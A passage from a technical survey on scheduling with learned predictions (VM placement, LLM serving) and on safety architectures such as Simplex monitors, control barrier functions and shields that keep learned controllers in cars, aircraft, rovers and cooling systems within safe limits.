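Cloud providers face a related problem when they assign virtual machines (VMs) to physical hosts. A host becomes empty only when its last VM ends, and Google needs empty hosts for very large VMs, software updates and saving power. Nobody knows in advance how long a customer will keep a VM. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88 percent of Google's VMs run for less than an hour, but the rest use 98 percent of the resources.

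A scheduler that predicts each VM's lifetime only once, at the start, accumulates errors. Suppose 1 percent of the VMs that a model predicts will be short-lived are actually long-lived. If a host receives 70 of these VMs, the chance that at least one is long-lived is just over 50 percent, and that VM keeps the host occupied for months. Microsoft developed a scheduler of this kind, but it was so sensitive to errors that the company deployed a more tolerant version with smaller gains.

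Google addresses this by predicting again while the VM is running. The model estimates the remaining lifetime from the VM's features and from how long it has already run. A VM that has outlived its forecast is more likely to belong to the long-lived group, so its expected remaining lifetime can increase as it runs. In one example, the model expects a lifetime of 0.2 days at the start, 4 more days if the VM is still running after a day, and 10 more days if it is still running after a week.

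LAVA is the name of the whole project and also of one of its three scheduling methods, and only one of the three has results from production:

| Method | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NILAS | Prefers hosts whose other VMs should end at about the same time or later | In production since early 2024 for one VM family, with 4 percentage points more empty hosts |
| LAVA | Fills gaps on a host with VMs from a much shorter lifetime class | Simulation on recorded workloads, with 6.5 points more empty hosts, against 6.1 for NILAS |
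| LARS | Moves the longest-lived VMs first when clearing a host, so that others end before their turn | Simulation with perfectly known lifetimes, with about 4.5 percent fewer moves |

In five pilots before the wider release, NILAS increased the share of empty hosts by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. It chooses only between hosts that the scheduler's higher-ranked rules rate equally, so a bad forecast cannot override a rule such as spreading tasks across hosts that are unlikely to fail together.

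Predicting again does not undo a bad placement, because a VM that has outlived its forecast is already occupying the host. NILAS can make this worse, since the host now looks suitable for other long-lived VMs, and each further underestimate keeps it occupied longer. LAVA is meant to break this cycle by sorting lifetimes into classes that differ by a factor of ten. Once a host is nearly full, LAVA adds only VMs from a lower class than the host's. If the host is still occupied after its deadline, LAVA moves it up a class.

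Frequent predictions also have to be fast. Google built the model, a set of decision trees, into the scheduler's program, where the median prediction takes about 9 microseconds. Separate prediction servers would have run on the system they were meant to schedule. Each new version of the model therefore goes through the scheduler's usual gradual release. The model needs retraining about once a month as workloads change.

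Ling and colleagues prove that a scheduler can need many more hosts if it never corrects its forecasts than if it does, with a gap proportional to the number of hosts. The theorem compares two versions of a learned scheduler and does not limit how far either can fall short of the best possible placement.

### Limits on change, and a scheduler without them

Google's Autopilot, which Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues described in 2020, adjusts how much processor time and memory each job may use and how many copies of it run. It bases these limits on recent usage plus a safety margin. It lowers the limits slowly after a peak and removes copies of a job gradually. On average, jobs under Autopilot left 23 percent of their reserved resources unused, compared with 46 percent for jobs that people configured by hand, and a tenth as many jobs suffered severely from running out of memory. The gradual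 changes give engineers time to react to a bad recommendation, but they do not provide a worst-case guarantee, because a job still fails if its memory use suddenly exceeds its limit.

Decima, a research system by Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), uses a neural network trained by trial and error to decide which part of a data-processing job to run next and on how many processors. On a cluster of 25 machines, it reduced the average completion time by at least 21 percent compared with hand-tuned rules. The network makes every decision directly, so there is no guaranteed limit on the delay if it meets a workload unlike those it was trained on.

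### Serving language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token of the prompt and the answer, the server stores intermediate results in memory, in the key-value cache. A request therefore takes up more memory as its answer grows, and the final length is unknown until the model produces an end marker.

*General Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling via Regime-Aware Routing* (2026) points out that in classical scheduling, a job of unknown length occupies a fixed amount of a resource while it runs. In KV-cache scheduling, a request uses more memory with each token it generates, so an unknown length also means unknown memory use. Suppose two requests are running, there is room for one more token, and each request still needs at least two. Pausing one does not help, because the paused request keeps its memory. The server has to cancel a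 request, discard the tokens it has generated, and restart it later.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) studies schedulers that receive a predicted range for the length of each answer, from ℓ to u tokens. The cautious algorithm, A_max, reserves memory for u tokens per request. It never runs out of memory as long as the range is correct, but it may leave much of it unused.

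For example, five requests each have a one-token prompt and a predicted answer of 1 to 4 tokens, and the memory holds 10 tokens. Every answer turns out to be one token long. A scheduler given these lengths in advance would run all five requests at once and finish them in one step, for a total completion time of 5. A_max reserves 5 tokens per request, so it runs two at a time, and the total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9.

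The other algorithm, A_min, starts from the lower end of the range:

1. It assumes that every answer will have ℓ tokens and starts as many requests as would then fit, beginning with those that have the lowest estimates.
2. If the next token would exceed the memory, it cancels running requests until the rest fit, again beginning with the lowest estimates.
3. For each cancelled request, it records the number of tokens generated so far as the new estimate and returns the request to the queue.

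In the example, A_min runs all five requests at once and achieves the optimal total of 5. If the answers had been longer, the memory would have been full after the first token, and A_min would have had to cancel two of the five.

Chen and colleagues measure both algorithms against a scheduler that knows every length in advance and starts the shortest requests first. For large memories, the worst-case ratio of A_max lies between

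(u/ℓ)(1 + √(u/ℓ))/2 and (u/ℓ)(1 + u/ℓ)/2.

If u is 100 times ℓ, that ratio is between 550 and 5,050. A_min's ratio grows only in proportion to log(u/ℓ). For negligible prompt lengths, a curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to computed values gives a ratio of about 2.3 when u is 100 times ℓ and 2.9 when u is 1,000 times ℓ. They also prove that, in the limit of large memory, no algorithm that doesn't know the lengths has a better ratio.

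Revising helps because the number of tokens generated so far is a lower bound on the answer's length. Once an answer reaches 40 tokens, any estimate below 40 can be raised towards the true length. A_max does not benefit, because the answer may still reach u. Cancelling a request wastes some work, but it also shows that the request is long, and A_min then leaves it until shorter ones have finished.

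A_min also does not depend on the upper end of the range, so an operator can set ℓ to 1, which is always correct, and use no learned component. In a simulation with up to 2,000 real chatbot conversations and a predicted range of 1 to 1,000 tokens for every answer, A_min was almost as fast as the scheduler given the true lengths. Narrower ranges reduced the gap.

The proofs assume that all requests are present at the start, that their prompts are equally long, and that a restarted request produces an answer of the same length. The last assumption fails when the server picks tokens at random, as most chatbots do.

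*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) addresses that randomness with a scheduler called TIE. In the paper's test of 1,000 prompts, each answered 100 times, the 90th percentile of answer lengths averaged 4.6 times the median for the same prompt. TIE therefore predicts a probability distribution of lengths for each request. It ranks requests by expected length plus a penalty based on the average of the longest 10 percent of the distribution, and it increases the penalty as the queue grows. TIE also improves the scores of long requests over time so that they don't wait forever.

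With an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 requests per second, TIE's average latency per token was 2.31 times lower than that of the best competing predictor and 4.73 times lower than with first come, first served. Most of the gain came from predicting a distribution. Ranking by expected length alone gave a latency of 0.75 seconds per token, and adding the penalty lowered this to 0.67.

The paper calls the expected length the consistency part of the score and the penalty the robustness part. This is only an analogy, because there is no proof of a competitive ratio. TIE also avoids interrupting requests that have started, and in the single-machine model no scheduler can have a useful guarantee under that restriction. If the predictor ranks many long requests as short, they can fill the server and block the requests behind them.

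Such errors become more likely when users bring new kinds of tasks. *LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) found that several length predictors ranked requests much less accurately when trained on one kind of conversation and tested on another. The paper's own predictor estimates length from the language model's internal state and updates itself after every eight finished requests. Under a large shift, the updates improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual lengths by 64.7 percent. In serving tests, average latency per token was 15.9 to 40.8 percent lower than with the other predictors. But short answers finish first, so the first updates after a shift include little data about the long answers that cause the worst delays.

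### Average delay and hard deadlines

All these schedulers aim to reduce average or total delay. A plant controller often has a hard deadline instead, and a late result counts as a failure. The two aims can conflict. Suppose two jobs take 1 second each, and a third takes 10 seconds and has to finish within 10. Running the shortest jobs first gives the lowest possible total completion time, 1 + 2 + 12 = 15 seconds, but misses the deadline. Running the long job first meets the deadline but raises the total to 33 seconds. A scheduler with a competitive ratio of 1 for total completion time would therefore miss the deadline.

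Classical real-time scheduling instead requires engineers to know each recurring task's deadline, the shortest time between two runs, and its worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long any run can take. A task's share of the processor is its worst-case execution time divided by the shortest time between runs. Liu and Layland proved in 1973 that if the tasks' shares add up to at most 1, always running the task with the earliest deadline meets every deadline. The result applies to independent tasks that the processor can interrupt and that must each finish before their next run.

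For example, one task reads sensors every 10 milliseconds and takes at most 4 milliseconds. Another computes a valve setting every 20 milliseconds and takes at most 10 milliseconds. The shares are 0.4 and 0.5, so both tasks always meet their deadlines. But if the second task's maximum of 10 milliseconds is only a prediction and one run takes 14, the processor may have 4 + 4 + 14 = 22 milliseconds of work to do in 20, and a task will miss its deadline.

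A better predictor does not solve this problem, because the proof requires a limit that no run exceeds. If 10 milliseconds is the 99.9th percentile of a correctly predicted distribution, a task that runs 50 times a second will still exceed it about 4,300 times a day. Predicting again during the run may give an earlier warning, but it does not provide the extra processor time the task needs. The predictor's own run time also counts against the deadline, so engineers need to know its maximum, not just the median of 9 microseconds that Google reports.

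A language model's run time has a hard limit, regardless of the predicted length, if the server stops every answer after a fixed number of tokens and engineers can bound the time per token. Predictions can still help to order less urgent work in the time that critical tasks leave free.

Engineers can also use an external timer to stop any task that exceeds its time limit. The other tasks then meet their deadlines, but the stopped task produces no result. If a valve needs a setting at that moment, a simpler component has to supply it.

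## Handing control to a verified fallback: the Simplex architecture

If a timer stops the task that was supposed to set a valve, the setting has to come from a fallback, a classical method that takes over when the learned component cannot do the job safely. The Simplex architecture, which Sha introduced for control systems, organises this takeover so that engineers can prove the whole system safe without proving anything about the learned part. It has three components:

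- The learned controller runs the machine in normal operation.
- The runtime monitor checks the running system at short intervals and decides whether the learned controller may keep acting.
- The fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified. It may be slow or wasteful, because its main task is to keep the machine safe.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) treat Simplex as one form of run time assurance, which also includes filters that correct single commands. The safety proof does not depend on the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. Testing alone would rarely be enough to show that the learned controller is safe. In commercial aviation, for example, the most serious failures may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate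 with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

### The recoverable set

A safety requirement divides a machine's states into allowed and forbidden ones. For a car driving towards a wall, every state before it hits the wall is allowed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is still allowed, but it would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time, so a monitor that waits for a forbidden state reacts too late.

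The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Let A be the set of allowed states, and let φ(t, x) be the state after time t if the system starts in state x with the fallback in control. The recoverable set is

R = {x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}.

The recoverable set R depends on the fallback, so a car with better brakes has a larger R. If the fallback takes control while the system is in R, the system stays in R.

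At each check, the monitor determines whether the system could leave R before a switch at the next check would take effect. If it could, the monitor switches to the fallback. Otherwise, the learned controller keeps control. The previous check ensured that the system will still be in R when the fallback takes over, so a system that starts safely never leaves R, whatever the learned controller does.

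### When to brake

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v and its brakes decelerate it at rate b. The monitor measures speed and distance every T seconds, and the brakes act τ seconds after it decides to switch. Assume for now that the car does not accelerate before braking begins.

Braking to a standstill takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) metres. It covers another vτ during the switching delay. The monitor also has to allow for the distance vT between checks, because the car may pass the critical point just after one. It therefore has to switch at the first check at which the remaining distance is no more than

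D = v(τ + T) + v²/(2b).

At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², a delay of 0.2 seconds and a check every 0.1 seconds, D is 6 + 40 = 46 metres. If the monitor allowed only for the 40 metres of braking, the car could hit the wall at almost 8 m/s.

If the learned controller can accelerate the car at up to a m/s² until the brakes act, the margin has to be larger. With s = τ + T, it becomes

D = vs + as²/2 + (v + as)²/(2b).

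For a = 3, this is 49.8 metres. Nearly all of the extra 3.8 metres is braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The proof therefore needs a limit on acceleration, which the engine's maximum power can provide without any assumption about the model.

The table shows how other changes affect the example.

| Change to the example | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| None | 46 m |
| The car can accelerate at 3 m/s² | 49.8 m |
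| The car can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the monitor checks only once a second | 81.9 m |
| The brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s² | 86 m |
| The measured distance may be 2 m too long and the measured speed 1 m/s too low | 52.4 m |

A simple formula can identify the recoverable states of a car heading for a wall, but machines with many variables usually have no such formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. Engineers can calculate in advance a region that lies inside the true recoverable set, although it may be much smaller. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback at every check and accept a state if the simulated path stays within the allowed states and ends in one known to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation adapts more easily to a changing environment, but long forecasts are more sensitive to sensor noise, and a simulation that tests only separate moments can miss a violation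 between them.

### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems around neural networks. In both, the network and the safety functions share a chip but run in separate virtual machines. A small program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart, which addresses Sha's requirement that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one.

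In the first system, a small network trained in simulation balances a pole at the end of a rotating arm. The fallback is a standard linear controller. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, which let them reduce the state to a single number that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and calculates this number in less than a microsecond. It switches to the fallback at 1 and returns control to the network only when the number falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's output arrives on time. In a test with a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability, and the fallback brought it back.

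Unlike the full switching rule, this monitor tests only the current state, not the states that the network's next command could lead to. A single bad command could in principle take the pole out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting those states. They left the prediction out because computing time was tight and the ellipsoid covers only part of the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated the fallback from points along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. The fallback recovered every time, but such sampling cannot prove that it always will.

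The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor of about 20 metres and measures distances with a LiDAR, a laser scanner. Near walls and obstacles, the fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone and 1 m/s in a closer one. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person must approve the restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The fallback capped the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course.

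Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment and tested the front ones at close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They justify the smaller size on the grounds that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack raised that limit to 2 m/s, so the justification no longer applied, although the run ended well.

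### Monitoring the machine or the model

Both monitors test the physical state. A monitor can instead examine the learned component, for example by estimating the model's confidence in its output or measuring how much an input differs from the training data. This can reveal problems that distance and speed do not show, such as a camera image unlike any in the training data.

But neither confidence nor novelty supports a proof without further assumptions. The braking proof relies on the car's speed, distance, brakes and engine, and it holds even if the learned controller always gives the worst possible command. A proof based on confidence would also have to assume that the model's confidence drops below the threshold before every dangerous mistake. Simplex is designed to avoid relying on such claims about how the learned component behaves on all inputs, and this one is often false. Nesti and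 colleagues point out that an input change too small for people to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. Novelty has a similar weakness, because a model can make mistakes on familiar inputs.

Choosing the threshold from test data does not give a worst-case guarantee, because distribution shift can change the error rate. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, and likewise warn that calibrating an empirical threshold does not make it a formal guarantee.

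A confidence test can still be a useful addition. The fallback works from every state in the recoverable set, so switching earlier than necessary does not invalidate the proof. But the confidence test must not be able to cancel a switch that the physical test requires.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A monitor that tests the physical state must first measure it, which is difficult on a road. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, uses a classical LiDAR algorithm to find obstacles that the learned system has missed. It provably detects any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + c tall, where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The detection distance limits the car's speed. With the brakes and delays of the first braking example, a car whose detector is certain to find an obstacle at 46 metres can safely travel at 20 m/s at most.

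This detector has no lane information, so the car may make an emergency stop for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane.

Certification standards prohibit the use of unverified outputs in a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions for an exception from a graph of which functions depend on which:

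- The safety layer may use a function if it neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition in their system.
- It may not use a function that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as shared image processing. A single fault there could disable both the detector and its backup.
- They also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a feedback loop that their proof does not cover.

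Under these conditions, the car remains safe if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, neither design guarantees safety, and using lane detection increases the risk. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident with probability 0.1, an unprotected obstacle fault does so with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. With both faults present, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give an accident probability of 10 percent for Perception Simplex, 50.5 percent for Synergistic Simplex and 91 percent with no safety layer. The conditions allow both faults to have a common cause, such as glare.

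Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position. They made the learned system ignore a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected system crashed every time, and both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, nothing crashed, but the designs differed in how often the car finished the route:

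| Design | Routes finished | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Before overriding an unsafe command, the safety layer can also send the planner the location of the missed obstacle and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the same safety check. Otherwise, the fallback brakes. In a separate simulator, a car using this method finished 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane.

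The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car and that all sensors work. The tests also assumed correct lane detection, so they did not measure the extra risk when it fails.

### Automatic takeover in fighter jets

The US Air Force has used automatic takeover in service for more than a decade, although the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path an automatic recovery would take and compares it with stored terrain data. According to Air Force Reserve Command, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that supervisors of this kind can also oversee complex flight controllers.

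Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 G. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor was still calling on him to recover when Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Before the system entered service, test pilots flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real use, this shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 550 would fail in service.

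Automatic ground collision avoidance has a good record in service, but the exact number of aircraft it has saved is uncertain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) cites a 2022 Air Force count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, considers only one of the three F-22 cases a definite save.

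These figures count only successes, so they do not give a failure rate. They also come from aircraft flown by pilots, who seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. A learned controller might reach the edge of the recoverable set far more often, and in situations that no pilot would get into.

The US Navy and Marine Corps have developed a counterpart, ATAWS, for older F/A-18 Hornets. It warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports 64 test flights, 16 of them to check that the system does not intervene unnecessarily, and a rollout planned for early 2026. These Hornets have manual throttles, so the fallback can move only the flight controls. The Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to a 2026 Aviation Week article.

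### Cooling Google's data centres

In data-centre cooling, the controller itself is a learned component. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, provided cooling recommendations that human operators carried out. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that a learned system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the most efficient ones that satisfy a set of safety constraints.

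According to the announcement, the system discards actions in which it has low confidence, then checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators. The local control system checks the action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the local system then returns to its conventional rules.

Google and DeepMind also gave up some efficiency for safety by restricting the system to a narrower operating range. Energy savings still rose from 12 percent at the start to about 30 percent after nine months. In 2022 DeepMind reported that trials with Trane Technologies, a maker of building control systems, saved about 9 and 13 percent at two other commercial sites.

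The 2018 announcement shows careful engineering, but it does not establish a worst-case guarantee because it did not give a recoverable set. A proof would need a calculation like the one for braking. Suppose a server room warms by at most 1 °C a minute without cooling, conventional control takes 3 minutes to stop the rise, and a monitor checks the temperature every minute. The monitor would have to switch to conventional control at 4 °C below the limit. If it checked every 5 minutes, the margin would have to be 8 °C.

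### Where the design reaches its limits

A monitor depends on its sensors. If their errors have a known limit, engineers can enlarge the margin, as in the last row of the braking table, but no margin covers a sensor that sticks or fails. Defense News' *Here's what caused an Air Force F-16 jet crash off South Korea* (2024) describes a flight in dense cloud on which the main attitude indicator, which shows the pilot where the horizon is, stopped working. The backup then gave false readings that disoriented the pilot. An automatic recovery that begins by rolling the aircraft upright also needs correct attitude readings. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, provided that the sensors do not fail together.

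The physical model can also be wrong. If the monitor is designed for a deceleration of 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², a car that switches at 46 metres can hit the wall at 14 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its model. They recommend models that include a range of possible behaviour, so the proof covers the worst case in that range.

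Planning for a wet road at all times raises the switching distance to 86 metres. If obstacles are usually closer than that, the fallback is in control most of the time, and the operator gains little from the learned controller. Perception Simplex finished only one route in ten for a similar reason. Slowing to 10 m/s reduces the wet-road distance to 23 metres. Engineers can also have the vehicle measure the road's grip as it drives, or verify a more capable fallback, such as one that can steer around an obstacle.

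The system can also switch repeatedly between controllers, as the fallback brings it just inside the boundary and the learned controller pushes it out again. Every state may be recoverable, but the machine makes no progress and wears out faster. To prevent this, the pendulum uses separate thresholds for leaving and resuming learned control, and the rover requires a person's approval before resuming it. But both methods keep the learned controller from operating for longer.

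The hardest cases are systems that cannot simply stop, such as an aeroplane in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. Circling uses fuel, so the fallback eventually has to land the aircraft as well. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can do this. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation outside tests, which was successful. One success is very little evidence of reliability, so confidence in such a fallback has to come from testing and analysis.

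Shutting down a power grid or a hospital ventilator can itself cause harm, so the fallback has to keep the service running, and engineers have to verify it for every condition in which it might take over. If no classical controller can run the system safely, the recoverable set is empty and Simplex cannot provide a guarantee.

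## Limiting or correcting each action before it takes effect

The Simplex architecture takes control away from the learned component whenever the fallback has to act. Designers can instead leave the learned component in control and either limit it to a fixed set of acceptable actions or correct each action before the machine carries it out.

### A menu of correct choices

A database can usually answer a query in several ways. To match customers with their orders, it can go through the orders once for each customer (a loop join), sort both tables and merge them, or build a hash table. All three methods return the same rows, but some may take far longer than others. The database's query optimiser estimates these times and picks a plan.

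Some learned optimisers build the whole plan themselves. They can beat classical optimisers on average and still be 100 times slower on some queries. Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020), in *Bao*, keep the classical optimiser and let a model choose only among 48 sets of hints, which are switches such as "do not use loop joins". Bao handles each query in three steps:

1. The classical optimiser produces one plan for each hint set.
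2. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
3. The database runs the plan with the best prediction and records the actual time.

Bao retrains the network after every 100 queries. It adds some randomness to the training so that it keeps trying alternatives.

Bad predictions cannot produce a wrong answer as long as every available hint set leads to a valid plan. Designers can check this in advance and exclude any set that fails, such as the one that forbids all three join methods.

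Hint sets can still produce a slow query plan. Forbidding loop joins makes one query in a standard benchmark three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. Zhao and colleagues point out that restricting the available choices does not by itself bound the competitive ratio. On one type of cloud machine, however, Bao cut the 99th-percentile query time from 130 seconds to under 20. When the researchers added a hint set whose plans were 100 times slower than the best, Bao tried it only once.

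Hints do not help on every workload. *LQRS* (2025) tested AutoSteer, a later system that also chooses hints, on the data-processing engine Spark SQL. AutoSteer was slower than Spark's own optimiser on three of four benchmarks, by up to 34 percent.

A timer could also limit the running time, as it does in Sha's sorting system. If the database cancels any hinted plan still running after 60 seconds and runs the classical optimiser's plan instead, a read-only query takes at most 60 seconds longer than it would without Bao, not counting the time spent choosing a plan.

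*Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes a more cautious version of the idea, used in SCOPE, Microsoft's internal data-processing system. SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules, and the learned component may switch only one of them on or off for each recurring job, so a bad change is easy to trace and reverse. Before a change takes effect, the optimiser must estimate a lower cost for the new plan. The job then runs as a test outside production, and a second model must predict that the change will cut processing time by at least 10 percent.

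In a test on 70 jobs, total processing time fell by 14.3 percent. The worst result was a 15 percent increase, compared with 100 percent in earlier work without the second model. About a fifth of the jobs took longer, one by about 45 percent.

### The closest safe action

A fixed menu works when every choice is acceptable in every state. In physical systems, whether an action is safe can depend on the state. Filling a tank quickly, for example, is harmless when the tank is half empty but dangerous when it is almost full. A safety filter checks each proposed action against the current state and changes or blocks it when necessary to keep a stated constraint satisfied.

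Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as follows. Let h(x) be a function that is zero or positive when state x is safe and negative otherwise. Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes, and choose a positive number α. The filter then selects the action u closest to the learned component's proposal that satisfies

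ḣ ≥ −αh.

This condition lets the safety margin h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Even if h always shrinks at the fastest permitted rate, its value after time t is h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. The argument does not depend on how the learned component chose its proposal.

Suppose the water in a tank must not rise above 10 metres, so h is 10 minus the level. At a level of 9 metres, h is 1. With α = 0.5 per minute, the level may then rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute. If the learned controller's action would raise it by 0.8 metres a minute, the filter reduces this to 0.5, but it would leave a rate of 0.3 unchanged. If an unmeasured inflow could add up to 0.1 metres a minute, the filter subtracts that full amount from the limit and allows only 0.4.

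A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 0.5 and no unmeasured inflow, the filter starts to reduce a request for 0.8 at a level of 8.4 metres, and with α = 2 it starts at 9.6 metres. A real filter recalculates at intervals. If it holds each action for T minutes, the tank is safe only when αT is at most 1. With α = 0.5, a filter that recalculates every three minutes could let the level rise from 9 metres to 10.5. With α = 2, it has to recalculate at least every 30 seconds.

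*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems, with one parameter that sets how early the filter intervenes. The filter keeps the system within its limits as long as disturbances stay within a known bound. The paper also presents a faster, learned approximation, but the guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

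### Checking that a safe continuation exists

In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the controller chooses the acceleration a. If h were just the distance to the wall, its rate of change would depend only on the car's current speed, which braking cannot change instantly. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter cannot enforce its condition in such a case, even if the actuators have no limits.

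The remedy is to subtract the braking distance. For a car at distance d and speed v, with brakes that can decelerate it at rate b, let

h = d − v²/(2b).

The condition then becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1). If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the wall, and b = 5 m/s², then h is 20 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and requires full braking only when h reaches zero. A Simplex monitor would let the learned controller drive unmodified for longer and then brake at full strength.

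For more complicated machines, Ames and colleagues construct h from a fallback manoeuvre such as braking or swerving. They simulate the manoeuvre from the current state and set h to the smallest safety margin along the path. The states in which h is zero or positive are the fallback's recoverable set. The filter must also calculate how h changes with each variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

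At every step, a predictive safety filter typically searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a state known to be safe. The machine carries out only the first action, and then the search starts again. If a later search fails, the machine can follow the rest of the previous sequence, which is safe if the model's predictions hold. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a filter of this kind that lets a learning algorithm experiment on a physical system.

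The search can find a safe course of action that a fixed fallback would miss, but it has to finish before the next action is due. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs that use a given backup controller instead of searching, and compares the states in which each design lets the learned component act without intervention.

### Shields for on-off decisions

A valve that can only be open or closed has no intermediate setting to use as a correction. For discrete choices like this, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017) calculate in advance which actions are allowed in each state and call the result a shield.

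Their example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. A shield that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

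Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits by treating control as a game against an opponent who chooses the flows. The algorithm finds every state from which the opponent can force a violation, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to such a state. The game for this small tank has 602 states. The shield either gives the learned component a list of allowed actions or replaces a forbidden action after the component has chosen it.

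The guarantee again depends on the model being accurate. If 3 litres a second can flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres can cause an overflow.

### Learned control of power grids

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) show why a grid operator would want to check a learned controller's actions. They tested learned controllers in simulation against an attacker who could alter the measurements by up to 5 percent. The attacker could query the controller but did not know how it worked internally.

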